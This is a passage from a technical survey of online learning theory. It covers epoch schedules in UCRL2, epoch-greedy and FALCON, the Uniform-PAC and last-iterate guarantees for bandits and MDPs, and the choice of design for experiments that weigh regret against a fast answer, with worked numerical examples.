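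Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difficulty by the diameter D. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and D is the largest such average over all pairs of states. In their proof, each change of policy adds at most D to the regret, since the learner may be in a state that suited the old policy but not the new one.

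The UCRL2 algorithm is optimistic. It finds the policy that would earn the most per step in the most favourable MDP consistent with the data, then follows that policy for an entire epoch. The epoch ends when the number of visits to some state-action pair during the epoch equals the number before it, or after one visit if the pair had never been visited. An epoch can therefore at most double the data on any pair the learner has already tried.

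This rule limits the number of policy changes. A state and action with N visits in total can have ended at most about 1 + log₂N epochs, because each time its count at least doubled. The sum over all SA combinations is largest when the T steps are evenly divided among them. Jaksch and colleagues' bound on the number of epochs is

SA·log₂(8T/(SA)).

With 20 states, 4 actions and a million steps, UCRL2 uses at most about 1,330 policies. If D is 10, changing policy adds at most 13,300 to its regret. Over a billion steps, the maximum number of policies rises only to about 2,130.

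Keeping a policy for so long does little harm. Even at the end of an epoch, the policy uses at least half of the data on every state-action pair tried before the epoch began, so the confidence widths are at most √2 times as large as they would be with up-to-date counts. If the learner updated at every visit, the widths over N visits would add up to at most about 2√N. With UCRL2's epochs, the limit is (√2 + 1)√N, about 20% more.

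Recomputing the policy only when the total number of steps doubles wouldn't have the same effect. A learner might visit a state once in its first million steps and get an unusually high reward. It could then spend the next million steps returning to that state because of that single observation. UCRL2 would recompute its policy after one more visit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

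34·DS√(AT·ln(T/δ)),

compared with a lower bound of 0.015·√(DSAT). Here regret is the difference between the learner's total reward and T times the best average reward per step. The upper bound is loose. With D = 10, 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 4.7 billion steps have passed.

Jaksch and colleagues also show that, with high probability, UCRL2 spends at most O(D²S²A·log(T/δ)/ε²) steps in epochs whose average loss per step is above ε. This resembles a mistake-count PAC bound, but it grows with T, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever stop making mistakes.

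### Training a model between epochs

In a contextual bandit, a learner often relies on a model trained on a fixed set of past rounds, as in ordinary machine learning. Retraining the model after every round would take a lot of computation. It also isn't obvious how a training method built for fixed data sets can guide a learner whose choices determine the data.

Epoch-greedy, Langford and Zhang's algorithm from the previous section, keeps these two activities apart. Each epoch starts with one exploratory round, in which the learner picks one of K actions at random. The learner then multiplies the observed reward by K and counts the reward of every other action as zero. On average, these estimates give the correct value for any policy, so each exploratory round provides information about every policy.

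The learner then finds the policy that did best on its exploratory rounds and plays it for about 1/εₙ rounds, where εₙ is the error bound after n exploratory rounds. It loses at most 1 in the exploratory round and, apart from rounding, at most 1 in total over the rounds that follow. As εₙ shrinks, the learner plays the best policy found so far for longer after each exploratory round. Langford and Zhang prove that the total loss is at most three times the best bound for a learner that knows T and does all its exploring first.

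With m policies, εₙ is of order √(K·ln m/n). For 2 actions and 1,000 policies, the error after 10,000 exploratory rounds is 0.037, ignoring the constant. The learner then plays its best policy for 27 rounds at a time. By this point it has played about 190,000 rounds, 5% of them exploratory.

If one policy is clearly better than the rest, the learner can explore much less. Langford and Zhang estimate the gap between the best two policies from the data and let the number of committed rounds grow exponentially with n. The regret is then of order K·(ln m + ln T)/Δ², where Δ is the true gap.

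In general, though, epoch-greedy can't do better than about T^(2/3), since it never becomes more selective about what it explores. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, fix this with an algorithm called FALCON. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known class F, whereas epoch-greedy only tries to match the best policy on its list. FALCON trains a model at the start of each epoch by ordinary regression, which means fitting predicted rewards to observed ones. It keeps the model until the epoch ends, and chooses actions as follows:

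1. Predict the reward of each action in the current context.
2. For each action other than the one with the highest prediction, compute the predicted shortfall g and give the action a probability of 1/(K + γg).
3. Give the remaining probability to the action with the highest prediction.

γ controls how heavily the learner relies on its model's predictions. It is of order √(Kn/log|F|), where n is the number of training rounds and |F| is the number of functions in the class. Suppose there are two headlines and 1,000 functions, and the model predicts click rates of 0.6 and 0.5 for a reader. Ignoring constants, the learner shows the second headline with probability 0.135 after 10,000 training rounds and 0.018 after a million. If the second prediction were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the probability after 10,000 rounds would be 0.035.

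According to the model, the average loss per round is the sum of g/(K + γg) over the other actions, which is less than K/γ. This is of order √(K·log|F|/n), the same order as the model's own error. If each epoch is as long as all the earlier ones combined, it adds regret of order √(Kn·log|F|). The geometric sum from the horizon-doubling trick then gives a total of order

√(KT·log|F|),

which is the best possible rate. For two actions, 1,000 functions and a million rounds, this is about 3,700. With 1,000 policies, epoch-greedy's rate gives about 24,000.

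FALCON trains about 20 models in a million rounds. An earlier algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, which is also optimal, needs about 540 calls to a much harder classification routine, ignoring constants and logarithms. Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB updates its model in every round.

If the learner knows T, it can train even less often. An epoch of ℓ rounds that starts after n rounds of data adds regret of order ℓ·√(K·log|F|/n), so it can last √(nT) rounds without exceeding the target rate. For a million rounds with a first epoch of 1,000, the learner would train after about 1,000, 33,000, 213,000 and 675,000 rounds. Simchi-Levi and Xu show that the number of trainings grows only like log log T.

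### How long an epoch can safely be

Sometimes the learner doesn't choose when its epochs end. A clinical trial, for example, may release its results only at irregular review dates. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, study learners that can update only at times set by someone else. For ordinary bandits, they measure the difficulty of a schedule by

α = the largest ratio of a batch's length to the number of rounds before it.

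Regret of order √(αKT) is provably achievable, up to logarithms, and for some schedules no algorithm can do better. Doubling epochs have an α of about 1, so they increase regret by at most a constant or logarithmic factor. If one batch is 100 times as long as everything before it, α is about 100 and the bound is ten times as large. Long batches may increase regret more on problems with clear gaps. Qiao and Wu's upper bound for these problems contains α², and in one example every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as α^1.5.

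*Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* (Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain, 2026) uses doubling epochs when the learner sees only some of the features of each action. A recommendation system, for example, may have incomplete descriptions of its products. If the full descriptions vary along only a few underlying dimensions, the learner can estimate these dimensions from the incomplete descriptions and fill in the missing features.

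Their algorithm estimates the pattern at the start of each epoch and keeps that estimate until the next. An estimate made after t rounds has an error of order 1/√t. An epoch that starts at round t and lasts t rounds loses order √t because of this error, and the losses from all the epochs add up to order √T. If the learner estimated the pattern only once, the total loss would be of order T^(2/3) at best, by the same calculation as for the site that could learn only from surveys.

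The pattern stays fixed within each epoch because updating it every round would repeatedly change the filled-in features of past actions, which the standard confidence bounds for linear bandits don't allow for. With a fixed pattern, each epoch is an ordinary linear bandit with a small additional error.

Thompson sampling draws a model at random, with probability proportional to how plausible it is given the data, and plays the best action under that model. *BFTS* (Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that add up the predictions of many decision trees. Computing the plausible models takes a long simulation, so the learner repeats it only when 8·ln t, rounded up, increases, where t is the round number. After the first few rounds, this happens each time the data have grown by about 13%. In an experiment with 10,000 rounds, the learner refits fewer than 75 times.

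Between refits, the learner draws from a stored collection of models. Deng and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √T for an ideal version that draws from the exact distribution in every round. Their proof doesn't cover the practical version's schedule or its simulation errors, but they cite related work in which Thompson sampling keeps near-optimal regret with only a logarithmic number of updates.

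### What a restart throws away

A learner that restarts to double its horizon discards everything it has learned. Suppose the site with two headlines restarts UCB1 after a million visitors. (UCB1 doesn't need restarts, but using it here makes the arithmetic easy.) If observed click rates equal the true ones, the site loses about 25 clicks on the next 1,000 visitors. Without the restart, it would have lost about 0.03 clicks.

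The regret bound allows for these jumps, but they may matter more to a user who wants a final answer. Just after a restart, the current learner has almost no data, so its recommendation is little better than a guess. The user should keep the recommendation from the last completed epoch until the new learner has collected a comparable amount of data.

Besson and Kaufmann also tried changing T in the algorithm's formula while keeping all the data. This worked better in their simulations, but it has no regret guarantee, and they say it can't be used with elimination algorithms. An arm that the learner eliminated under a short horizon might need more testing under a longer one.

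A model can be refitted without discarding data. Deng and colleagues start each simulation from scratch, to avoid getting stuck on one kind of tree, but they fit it to all past rounds. Epoch-greedy, by contrast, never trains on the rounds in which it plays its best policy, because those rounds show only the actions that this policy chooses. In the example with 190,000 rounds, it leaves 95% of the data unused.

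Dasarathy and colleagues use incomplete descriptions from all earlier rounds to estimate the pattern, but only the current epoch's rewards to learn which actions are good. In some experiments, they instead fill in all the past actions again at the start of each epoch and reuse the old rewards. They leave the analysis of this version to future work because the pattern and the reused data depend on each other.

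### When the data decide where an epoch ends

An epoch whose end depends on the data can give a misleading picture of the rounds inside it. Suppose a site shows the better headline and ends an epoch as soon as a visitor doesn't click. While the epoch is running, every visitor so far has clicked, so the observed click rate is 100%, even though the next visitor will click with probability 0.6.

Sakaue and Yoshida (2026), in *From Average Sensitivity to Small-Loss Regret Bounds under Random-Order Model*, explain how this interferes with a doubling trick. In their model, an opponent chooses all the data points in advance, and the learner receives them in random order. After each round, the learner retrains on the points it has seen. The best setting for the training method depends on the total loss of the best fixed decision, which the learner doesn't know.

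The learner can guess this total and keep its settings fixed until the smallest achievable loss on the current epoch's data exceeds the guess, then double the guess and restart. But the proof for fixed settings compares a point the learner has already seen with the next one, and relies on the two being interchangeable. This stopping rule can break that interchangeability. Suppose two points remain, a and b, where a would keep the loss below the guess and b would push it above. Before the learner sees either, both orders are equally likely. But if the epoch is still running after the first of them, that point must have been a, and b comes next.

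This shows only that the existing proof doesn't cover the doubling trick here, and the trick's regret may still be low. Sakaue and Yoshida suggest fixing the ends of the epochs in advance or analysing the stopping rule separately. Their own algorithm has no epochs and instead adjusts its settings a little in every round. The proof accounts for how those changes affect regret.

UCRL2's epochs also end at times that depend on the data, but this causes no difficulty because, with high probability, its confidence bounds hold at every step simultaneously.

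Qiao and Wu found a case in which the usual doubling trick fails. A learner follows one of several experts and observes how all of them did at the end of each batch. The best learning rate depends on the sum of the squared batch lengths, which is unknown in advance. The learner can guess a limit for this sum and restart with twice the limit when the sum exceeds it, but a single long batch can exceed the limit by any amount before its length is revealed. On some problems, this leads to regret of order T, while a learner given the batch lengths in advance could achieve order T^(3/4). Qiao and Wu's version bounds the loss in the batch that exceeds the limit separately and bases the next limit on the actual sum of squares. It achieves the same T^(3/4) rate without being given the batch lengths.

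## Guarantees that cover both goals at once

Phased elimination serves both goals, but it can permanently discard the best arm with probability up to δ. Dann and colleagues proved that a learner with a finite mistake bound can't fully avoid this kind of flaw. They then defined Uniform-PAC, a guarantee that implies good regret and PAC bounds in all but a fraction δ of runs. Liu and colleagues later strengthened it to cover every round.

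### Why the strictest promises conflict

According to the theorem of Dann and colleagues, no algorithm can do both of the following on every two-armed bandit with 0/1 rewards:

- keep its expected regret growing more slowly than T, for all T;
- satisfy a finite mistake-count PAC bound when ε is small.

The proof compares two cases. In the first, the headlines have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the site guarantees that, with probability 0.95, it will show the worse one at most 20 times in total. In the second case, the first headline's rate is still 0.6, but the other's is 0.7.

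The site can tell these worlds apart only by showing the second headline. A visitor who sees it fails to click with probability 0.5 in the first world and 0.3 in the second. A failure to click is therefore 0.6 times as likely in the second world as in the first, and a click is more likely, so any sequence of up to 20 responses is at least 0.6²⁰ times as likely in the second world. So in the second world, the site gives up on the second headline after at most 20 showings with probability at least 0.95 × 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 29,000.

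In those runs, it loses 0.1 clicks on every later visitor. Its total expected regret therefore grows in proportion to T, by at least about 0.0000035 per visitor. Raising the limit above 20 makes such runs less likely, but their probability never reaches zero. To keep expected regret sublinear in the second world, the site has to show the worse headline infinitely often in the first, which violates any finite mistake bound for ε below 0.1.

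The conflict concerns runs that never end. With a limit of 1,000 showings, the factor 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻²²², so the regret in this proof would be too small to notice. A site that expects a million visitors can also run an elimination algorithm with δ set to one in a million. Failures then add at most 0.1 to the expected regret, and the mistake bound still holds.

A high-probability regret bound avoids the conflict because it does not limit regret in the worst fraction δ of runs. If δ is 0.05, a site can stop showing the better headline in one run out of 29,000 and still satisfy the bound.

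### Learners that choose at random

The proof assumes that the learner's past data determine which arm it plays next. Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that the conclusion changes if the learner chooses at random and mistakes are counted using the gap of the randomised policy. A site that shows the worse headline with probability 0.02 has a policy gap of 0.002, which is not a mistake at ε = 0.01, whichever headline the visitor sees. The site can therefore keep testing the worse headline forever while its policy gap shrinks to zero.

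Thompson sampling works this way. Sukenik and Merlis prove that its expected number of mistakes is finite for every ε, at most of order

(K/ε) × (sum of ln(3KΔ/ε)/Δ over the arms with a gap of at least ε/K).

Its expected regret is also close to optimal. The gap of its policy tends to zero with probability 1, so no fraction δ of runs fails permanently. The same paper shows that no deterministic algorithm can have a finite expected number of mistakes at every ε on every bandit with 0/1 rewards. A weakness of the bound is that converting it into a PAC guarantee by Markov's inequality gives a factor of 1/δ instead of log(1/δ).

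A learner that doesn't know ε also makes more mistakes than one that does. If the site shows the worse headline about 49 ln t times in t visits, the lowest rate possible under Lai and Robbins's bound, visitor t sees that headline with probability about 49/t. The gap of the site's policy is then about 4.9/t, which stays above ε until about visitor 4.9/ε. Sukenik and Merlis similarly prove that, for small ε, a learner with very low regret on every problem makes at least about 3/(8Δε) mistakes in expectation for each inferior arm.

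A learner that knows ε can first eliminate bad arms and then play the arm with the best average, except that it picks an arm at random with probability ε/4. It makes on the order of ln(K/ε²)/Δ² mistakes per bad arm in expectation. For the two headlines and an ε of one in a million, that is about 2,800, ignoring constants, compared with 3.75 million from the lower bound. But it never stops making random choices, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

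Randomising helps only if a policy is judged by its average quality. A patient who receives the worse treatment by chance is still worse off. If each treatment given is judged individually, a low-regret learner never stops making mistakes.

### Low regret with endless mistakes

Dann and colleagues show that any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, allows infinitely many mistakes. Their example is a learner that plays the best policy except in occasional rounds, spaced out so that its regret stays within the bound.

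The earlier learner, which has a gap of 0.5 in every round whose number is a perfect square, behaves the same way. If its bad rounds are instead 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its regret after a billion rounds is only 4.5, but it never stops making mistakes.

Such learners are artificial because they need the best policy as an input. But ordinary low-regret algorithms, such as UCB1 and UCB-VI, also keep taking bad actions.

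### Uniform-PAC

An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if

P(N(ε) > F(ε) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ,

where N(ε) is again the number of rounds with a gap above ε. The bound F(ε) may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem. An ordinary mistake-count bound covers one ε that the user has chosen in advance. Here, a single failure probability δ covers all values of ε, so the learner can't stop improving once it reaches a chosen accuracy.

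When the guarantee holds, only finitely many rounds have a gap above any given ε, so the gap tends to zero. The guarantee also limits regret. To see this, add up the gaps by error level instead of by round:

R(T) = ∫₀ᴴ N_T(ε) dε,

where N_T(ε) is the number of mistakes at level ε in the first T rounds, and H is the largest possible gap. Take the five gaps 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. Three of them are above ε when ε is below 0.1, and two are when ε is between 0.1 and 0.5. The integral is 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, which is the sum of the gaps.

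Now suppose that N(ε) is at most C/ε² for every ε. There can't be more than T mistakes in T rounds, so N_T(ε) is at most the smaller of T and C/ε². These are equal at ε₀ = √(C/T). The levels below ε₀ contribute at most

T·ε₀ = √(CT),

and the levels above it contribute at most

∫ C/ε² dε = C/ε₀ − C/H ≤ √(CT).

Regret is therefore at most 2√(CT), for all T at once. For C = 100 and a million rounds, this bound is 20,000. The earlier explore-then-commit bound, which relies on a single ε, is about 88,000 even with the best choice of ε, because it assumes the largest possible gap in every round that counts as a mistake.

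Dann and colleagues prove more generally that a mistake bound of order C₁/ε + C₂/ε² implies a regret bound of order √(C₂T) + max(C₁, C₂), with both bounds holding up to logarithmic factors.

### Bonuses that stop growing

Dann and colleagues found no existing algorithm that was Uniform-PAC. Removing the stopping rule from a PAC algorithm doesn't make it Uniform-PAC, because its confidence bounds cover only a finite number of episodes. Low-regret algorithms keep learning, but their bonuses of order √(log T/n) grow for any action they don't take, so they retry every action forever.

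The solution is a bonus that depends on n, the number of times the learner has tried the action, and not on T. The bonus has to be valid for every n at once. One way to ensure this is to let the bound fail with probability of order δ/n² after n tries, as successive elimination does. This gives a bonus of order √(ln n/n), which would be enough for a Uniform-PAC guarantee.

A tighter width comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. Over an infinite run, the average of n independent rewards keeps straying from its mean by an amount of order √(ln ln n/n), but it eventually stops making larger deviations. No confidence bound that holds at all times can therefore shrink faster than this rate. Dann and colleagues use the width

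φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ))/n),

taking ln ln n as zero when n is below e. The double logarithm hardly grows. It is 2.6 at a million tries and 3.3 at a trillion, while ln n doubles from 13.8 to 27.6.

For the two headlines, with one state, one step and δ = 0.05, the width falls below the gap of 0.1 after 1,046 tries. If observed click rates equal the true ones, an optimistic site with this bonus shows the worse headline 1,046 times in all and loses about 105 clicks. UCB1 has lost 249 clicks after a million visitors, and its regret is still growing.

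Once the number of visitors T exceeds about 2 billion, 1,046 showings are fewer than the Lai–Robbins rate of 49 ln T. This doesn't contradict the Lai–Robbins theorem, which covers only learners with low expected regret on every problem, and a learner with the new bonus may permanently stop showing the best arm in a small fraction of runs.

### UBEV

UBEV (upper bounding the expected next state value) is the algorithm that Dann and colleagues built with this bonus. Like UCB-VI, it plans backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state and action at step h, it computes

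Q = min{1, r̂ + φ} + min{max V, V̂ + (H − h)φ}.

Here r̂ is the average observed reward, V̂ is the estimated value of the next state, and max V is the highest optimistic value of any state at the next step. The only parameter to set is δ.

The accuracy ε appears only in the proof. For a given ε, the proof leaves out states that the current policy reaches at a given step with probability below ε/(3H²S). There are at most HS such step-state pairs, and each can affect the value by at most H when reached, so together they account for at most ε/3. Among the remaining states and actions, the gap can be large only if some bonuses are still large. An episode with a large gap is likely to visit those states and shrink their bonuses, so there can't be many such episodes. This argument applies to the same run for every ε.

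With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) × min{1 + εS²A, S},

for every ε at once and ignoring logarithms. The regret after T episodes is at most of order

H²(√(SAT) + S³A²),

again ignoring logarithms. When ε is below 1/(S²A), the mistake bound exceeds the lower bound of order SAH³/ε² by only a factor of H and logarithms. The main term of the regret bound is a factor of √H above the best possible rate.

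These results are for high accuracy and long runs. With 20 states and 4 actions, ε must be below 0.0006 for the mistake bound to be this close to the lower bound. For ε = 0.5 and 10 steps, the mistake bound is 64 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the lower-bound formula gives 320,000. In the regret bound, √(SAT) becomes the larger term only after about 205 million episodes.

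Dann and colleagues also compared UBEV with other optimistic algorithms on randomly generated MDPs with 3 actions, 10 steps, and 5, 50 or 200 states. About 85% of the rewards were zero, and all the algorithms were given the rewards and had to learn only the transitions. UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCB-VI that differed essentially only in how fast its bonus shrank. This supports the claim that the iterated logarithm helps in practice as well as in the proof.

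The comparison with the PAC algorithms is weaker evidence of their relative speed. Some of these algorithms wait for a large amount of data before they change policy, and three would not have changed policy once in 10 million episodes, even with 5 states. To see any learning, the experimenters shortened the waiting times by a factor of 1,000 for two of the algorithms and a million for the third, which invalidated their guarantees. The published curves show a single run for each problem size, though other random seeds gave similar results.

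### A bound on every round

A Uniform-PAC bound limits the number of bad rounds but not when they happen. With a mistake bound of 100/ε², a learner may play up to 400 rounds with a gap above 0.5, and some of them could come after a billion good rounds. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial, where patients should receive better treatments as the data accumulate.

Their uniform last-iterate guarantee (ULI) requires that

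P(Δ(πₜ) ≤ F(t) for every round t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where F(t) is a power of 1/t multiplied by logarithmic factors. Suppose that F(t) = √(C/t). The gap can then exceed ε only in rounds before C/ε², so the learner makes at most C/ε² mistakes at every level ε. ULI therefore implies Uniform-PAC. Adding up √(C/t) over T rounds also shows directly that regret is at most 2√(CT).

Unlike an ordinary regret bound, the guarantee also makes it safe to recommend the last policy played. Once F(t) has fallen to ε, the learner can stop in any round, and its current policy will satisfy the (ε, δ)-PAC guarantee.

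F(t) can't shrink faster than about t^(−1/2) on every bandit. If it were of order t^(−0.6), for example, regret would be at most of order T^0.4, which would contradict the √T lower bound. This limit applies to the hardest problems, and on a fixed bandit with clear gaps, the gap of the played arm can reach zero and stay there.

### Elimination succeeds where optimism fails

Successive elimination and phased elimination both achieve the t^(−1/2) rate, up to logarithms. In successive elimination, every surviving arm has had at least about t/K pulls after t rounds. An arm with a gap well above √(K/t) would already look worse than the best arm, and an eliminated arm never returns. Liu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm still in play has a gap of at most

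√(14K·ln(4Kt²/δ)/t).

For the two headlines and δ = 0.05, this is 0.26 at visitor 10,000 and falls below 0.1 at about visitor 77,000. After that, the site never shows the worse headline.

UCB1 can't satisfy any useful ULI guarantee, because its growing bonus makes it pull bad arms arbitrarily late. The lil'UCB algorithm uses an iterated-logarithm bonus and pulls each bad arm only a finite number of times, but it can still pull one very late. Liu and colleagues prove that, on two arms with fixed rewards and a small gap Δ, lil'UCB last pulls the worse arm at a round t of order at least 1/Δ⁴. The gap at that round is therefore at least of order t^(−1/4), not t^(−1/2).

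The reason is that an optimistic learner compares two bonuses. When the worse arm's bonus exceeds Δ by only a small amount, the learner won't pull that arm until the better arm's bonus falls below that amount, which can take a very long time. In the example with 1,046 showings, the site shows the worse headline for the 1,000th time at about visitor 2.4 million, and for the last time at about visitor 11 billion. These late showings add almost nothing to the regret, but they matter to a user who needs every round to be good. It is still unknown whether lil'UCB satisfies a weaker ULI guarantee.

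Playing the best-looking arm with a little random exploration doesn't fix this, because the learner's loss per round then falls only at a rate of about t^(−1/3), by the same trade-off as in the survey example. As *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) explains, the learner should explore only among arms that are still plausibly good, because the loss from exploring then falls as well.

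Liu and colleagues show that a low-regret algorithm can do this exploration. They run the algorithm in phases, each twice as long as the last, and eliminate arms at the end of each phase. Because the algorithm pulls some arms rarely, the estimates give more weight to the rewards from those arms. The method works with algorithms such as Exp3.P, because Exp3.P always gives each arm a minimum probability. Exp3.P was designed for rewards that an opponent may choose. The resulting guarantee has the same rate as that of phased elimination.

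Some algorithms that choose arms at random perform well in individual rounds without eliminating arms. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2025), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, study Tsallis-INF, which estimates each arm's total loss and gives low probability to arms with high estimates. They prove that, on any fixed bandit, its expected gap in round t is at most of order 1/t. Logarithmic regret is consistent with this rate but doesn't imply it.

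This result is weaker than ULI in one respect, because it holds on average over runs rather than for all the rounds of a single run at once. The bound also contains K⁵·ln⁴(2K)/Δ⁸, which is about 12 billion for the two headlines. Ignoring a further constant, the bound is not useful for them until more than 100 billion rounds have passed.

### Every round in a Markov decision process

Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm with a ULI guarantee for MDPs with known rewards. It starts with a list of all deterministic policies and works in phases:

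1. As in MOCA, explore with an artificial reward for trying uncertain actions. Run a version of UCB-VI on this reward, using only policies that are still on the list.
2. Use the data to estimate the real value of every policy on the list.
3. Remove the policies that are clearly worse than the best one.

Because policies share data, their number enters the guarantee only through a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in episode t is at most of order

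√(S³AH⁵/t)·log(tSAH/δ).

This bound has the best possible dependence on t, but the algorithm is impractical because, like PEDEL, it lists every deterministic policy. With 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, the bound reaches 0.5 only after about 13 billion episodes, even ignoring logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve the same guarantee, perhaps by eliminating single actions instead of whole policies.

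### Larger problems and games

Counting visits to each state doesn't work when there are too many states. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends Uniform-PAC to problems where the learner predicts values from known features. For linear bandits, its algorithm sorts past rounds into levels, each with its own estimate and confidence radius. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extends the guarantee further, to general model classes with a small eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier observations can still mispredict the next one.

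These extensions rely on assumptions about the class of models. A common one, Bellman completeness, requires that planning one step back from any value function in the class gives another function in the class. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this can rarely be checked in practice. Steier lists Uniform-PAC guarantees for kernel methods and very large models, under conditions that a user can test on data, as an open problem.

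Requiring every round to be good weakens the guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor in the worst case in a plain bandit, but it can weaken it much more in games. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies zero-sum games in which two players learn independently and each sees only the rewards of its own actions. Their average strategies can approach an optimal pair at a rate of T^(−1/2), but their last-round strategies can't, in general, do better than T^(−1/4).

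In some games, one player's optimal strategy makes all the other player's actions equally good. As the first player approaches that strategy, the differences in reward between the second player's actions shrink to zero, so the second player learns more slowly. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) reports that Fiegel and colleagues have since matched the T^(−1/4) rate, up to logarithms, and that faster rates are possible when players also see each other's actions.

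### Easy problems can still take too long

According to Steier, Uniform-PAC shows that PAC and regret are two views of the same statistical challenge. This is fair for worst-case rates in tabular MDPs, but neither Uniform-PAC nor ULI guarantees the fastest possible identification on easier problems.

In the two-step MDP from earlier, the fastest learner makes most of its 2,760 visits to the rare state s₂ by taking a first action with a gap of 1. A learner with a mistake bound of C/ε² can take that action at most about C times. If C is 100, the other 2,660 visits must come from taking the good first action. That takes about 266,000 episodes, compared with 5,520 for the fastest learner.

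If C is 10,000, the mistake bound allows enough bad first actions but doesn't require the learner to take them. ULI also restricts when the learner can take them. With F(t) = √(C/t), the learner can't choose the bad first action with probability 1 after round C, even if it has taken that action only a few times before.

To know when to stop, a Uniform-PAC learner also needs an upper bound on the gap of its current policy, like the one that BPI-UCBVI computes. Steier recommends using such bounds, known as policy certificates, to decide when to deploy a policy. On an easy problem, a certificate may reach the required accuracy long before the worst-case bound does, but it doesn't make the learner collect the most informative data.

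## Choosing when both learning losses and a fast answer matter

Many A/B tests matter both to the participants and to the people who will later use the chosen version. Participants benefit if few of them see the worse version, while later users benefit from a quick and correct answer. The designer can weigh these interests against each other by adding all the losses into a single sum.

### Adding up the costs

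Suppose that n people will visit the site in total. The test ends after τ of them, and everyone else gets the recommended policy π̂. Each round of testing also costs c, which might cover staff time or the value of another test that has to wait. The expected total cost is

E[R(τ) + c·τ + (n − τ)·Δ(π̂)].

The first term is the regret during the test, the second is the penalty for delay, and the third is the loss from a wrong answer.

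This sum also tells the designer how much confidence to ask for. With equal sampling of two headlines and a known gap Δ, the test takes 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ² visitors. Its cost, including delay, is (Δ + 2c)·ln(1/δ)/Δ², and a wrong answer adds at most about δnΔ on average. The total is smallest at

δ = (Δ + 2c)/(nΔ³).

For click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, a million visitors and no penalty for delay, the best δ is 1 in 10,000, and the total loss is about 102 clicks. The loss is 138 clicks at a δ of one in a million and 1,046 at one in a hundred, so requiring too much confidence loses far fewer clicks than requiring too little. The best δ is proportional to 1/n, so ln(1/δ) grows like ln n. A designer who doesn't know the gap between the click rates can set δ = 1/n.

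The better sampling rule depends on c. In the earlier comparison, which used Track-and-Stop's stopping rule and δ = 0.000001, equal sampling needed about 4,500 visitors and lost 227 clicks, while UCB1 needed about 29,000 visitors and lost 127. The table adds the loss from delay, in clicks.

| Cost of delay per visitor | Total, equal sampling | Total, UCB1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 227 | 127 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 156 |
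| 0.01 | 272 | 417 |
| 0.1 | 680 | 3,027 |

The two are equal when c is about 0.004, or one click for every 250 visitors. Even a small penalty for delay makes equal sampling the better choice here.

### How often to show the leader

There are better designs between these two. Suppose a test gives the worse headline a fixed share q of its visitors. With click rates near one half, each visitor provides about 2q(1 − q)Δ² of evidence on average. The test needs ln(1/δ) in total, so its length is at least about

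ln(1/δ)/(2q(1 − q)Δ²),

and its regret is qΔ times that, or ln(1/δ)/(2(1 − q)Δ). The next table uses δ = 0.000001 and leaves out the extra evidence that a stopping rule needs when it checks the data repeatedly.

| Share shown the worse headline | Visitors in the test | Clicks lost | Total cost if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,760 | 138 | 166 |
| 30% | 3,290 | 99 | 132 |
| 10% | 7,680 | 77 | 154 |
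| 1% | 69,800 | 70 | 768 |

Raising the share from 1% to 10% cuts the test to a ninth of its length and loses only seven more clicks. The best share is (√(c² + cΔ) − c)/Δ, which is 9% for c = 0.001, 23% for c = 0.01 and 41% for c = 0.1.

Qin and Russo's *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) develops a theory of this trade-off for any number of arms and a wide range of cost functions. Their formula becomes the Lai–Robbins bound when nearly all the cost is regret, and Garivier and Kaufmann's bound for identification when every pull has the same cost.

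They find that costs affect only one part of the design, the share of pulls that goes to the best arm. The designer should divide the rest among the other arms so that the evidence against each grows at the same rate. This balance depends only on the statistics, so it is the same whatever the designer wants to minimise.

A small change to Thompson sampling can balance learning losses against the need for a fast answer. Top-two Thompson sampling draws arms as Thompson sampling does until it has two different ones, the leader and the challenger. It plays the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Thompson sampling, and lowering β from there shortens the test.

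Qin and Russo simulated six arms with means of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, normally distributed noise of variance 1, and a population of 100 million. Lowering β from near 1 made the test far shorter and barely changed total regret. Top-two sampling also beat ε-greedy on both measures, because ε-greedy explores the worst arm as often as the runner-up.

The theory assumes the population is so large that finding the best arm is worth almost any amount of testing. Qin and Russo say the theory doesn't apply to small populations, expensive experiments or nearly undetectable differences between arms, where quickly choosing a slightly worse arm may be better.

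### Widening the bonus

An optimistic learner can also be adjusted with a single parameter. Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, use one confidence width for deciding when to stop and a wider one for choosing arms. For rewards whose noise has variance at most σ², the stopping width after n pulls is

w(n) = √(2σ²·ln(3·ln²n/δ)/n).

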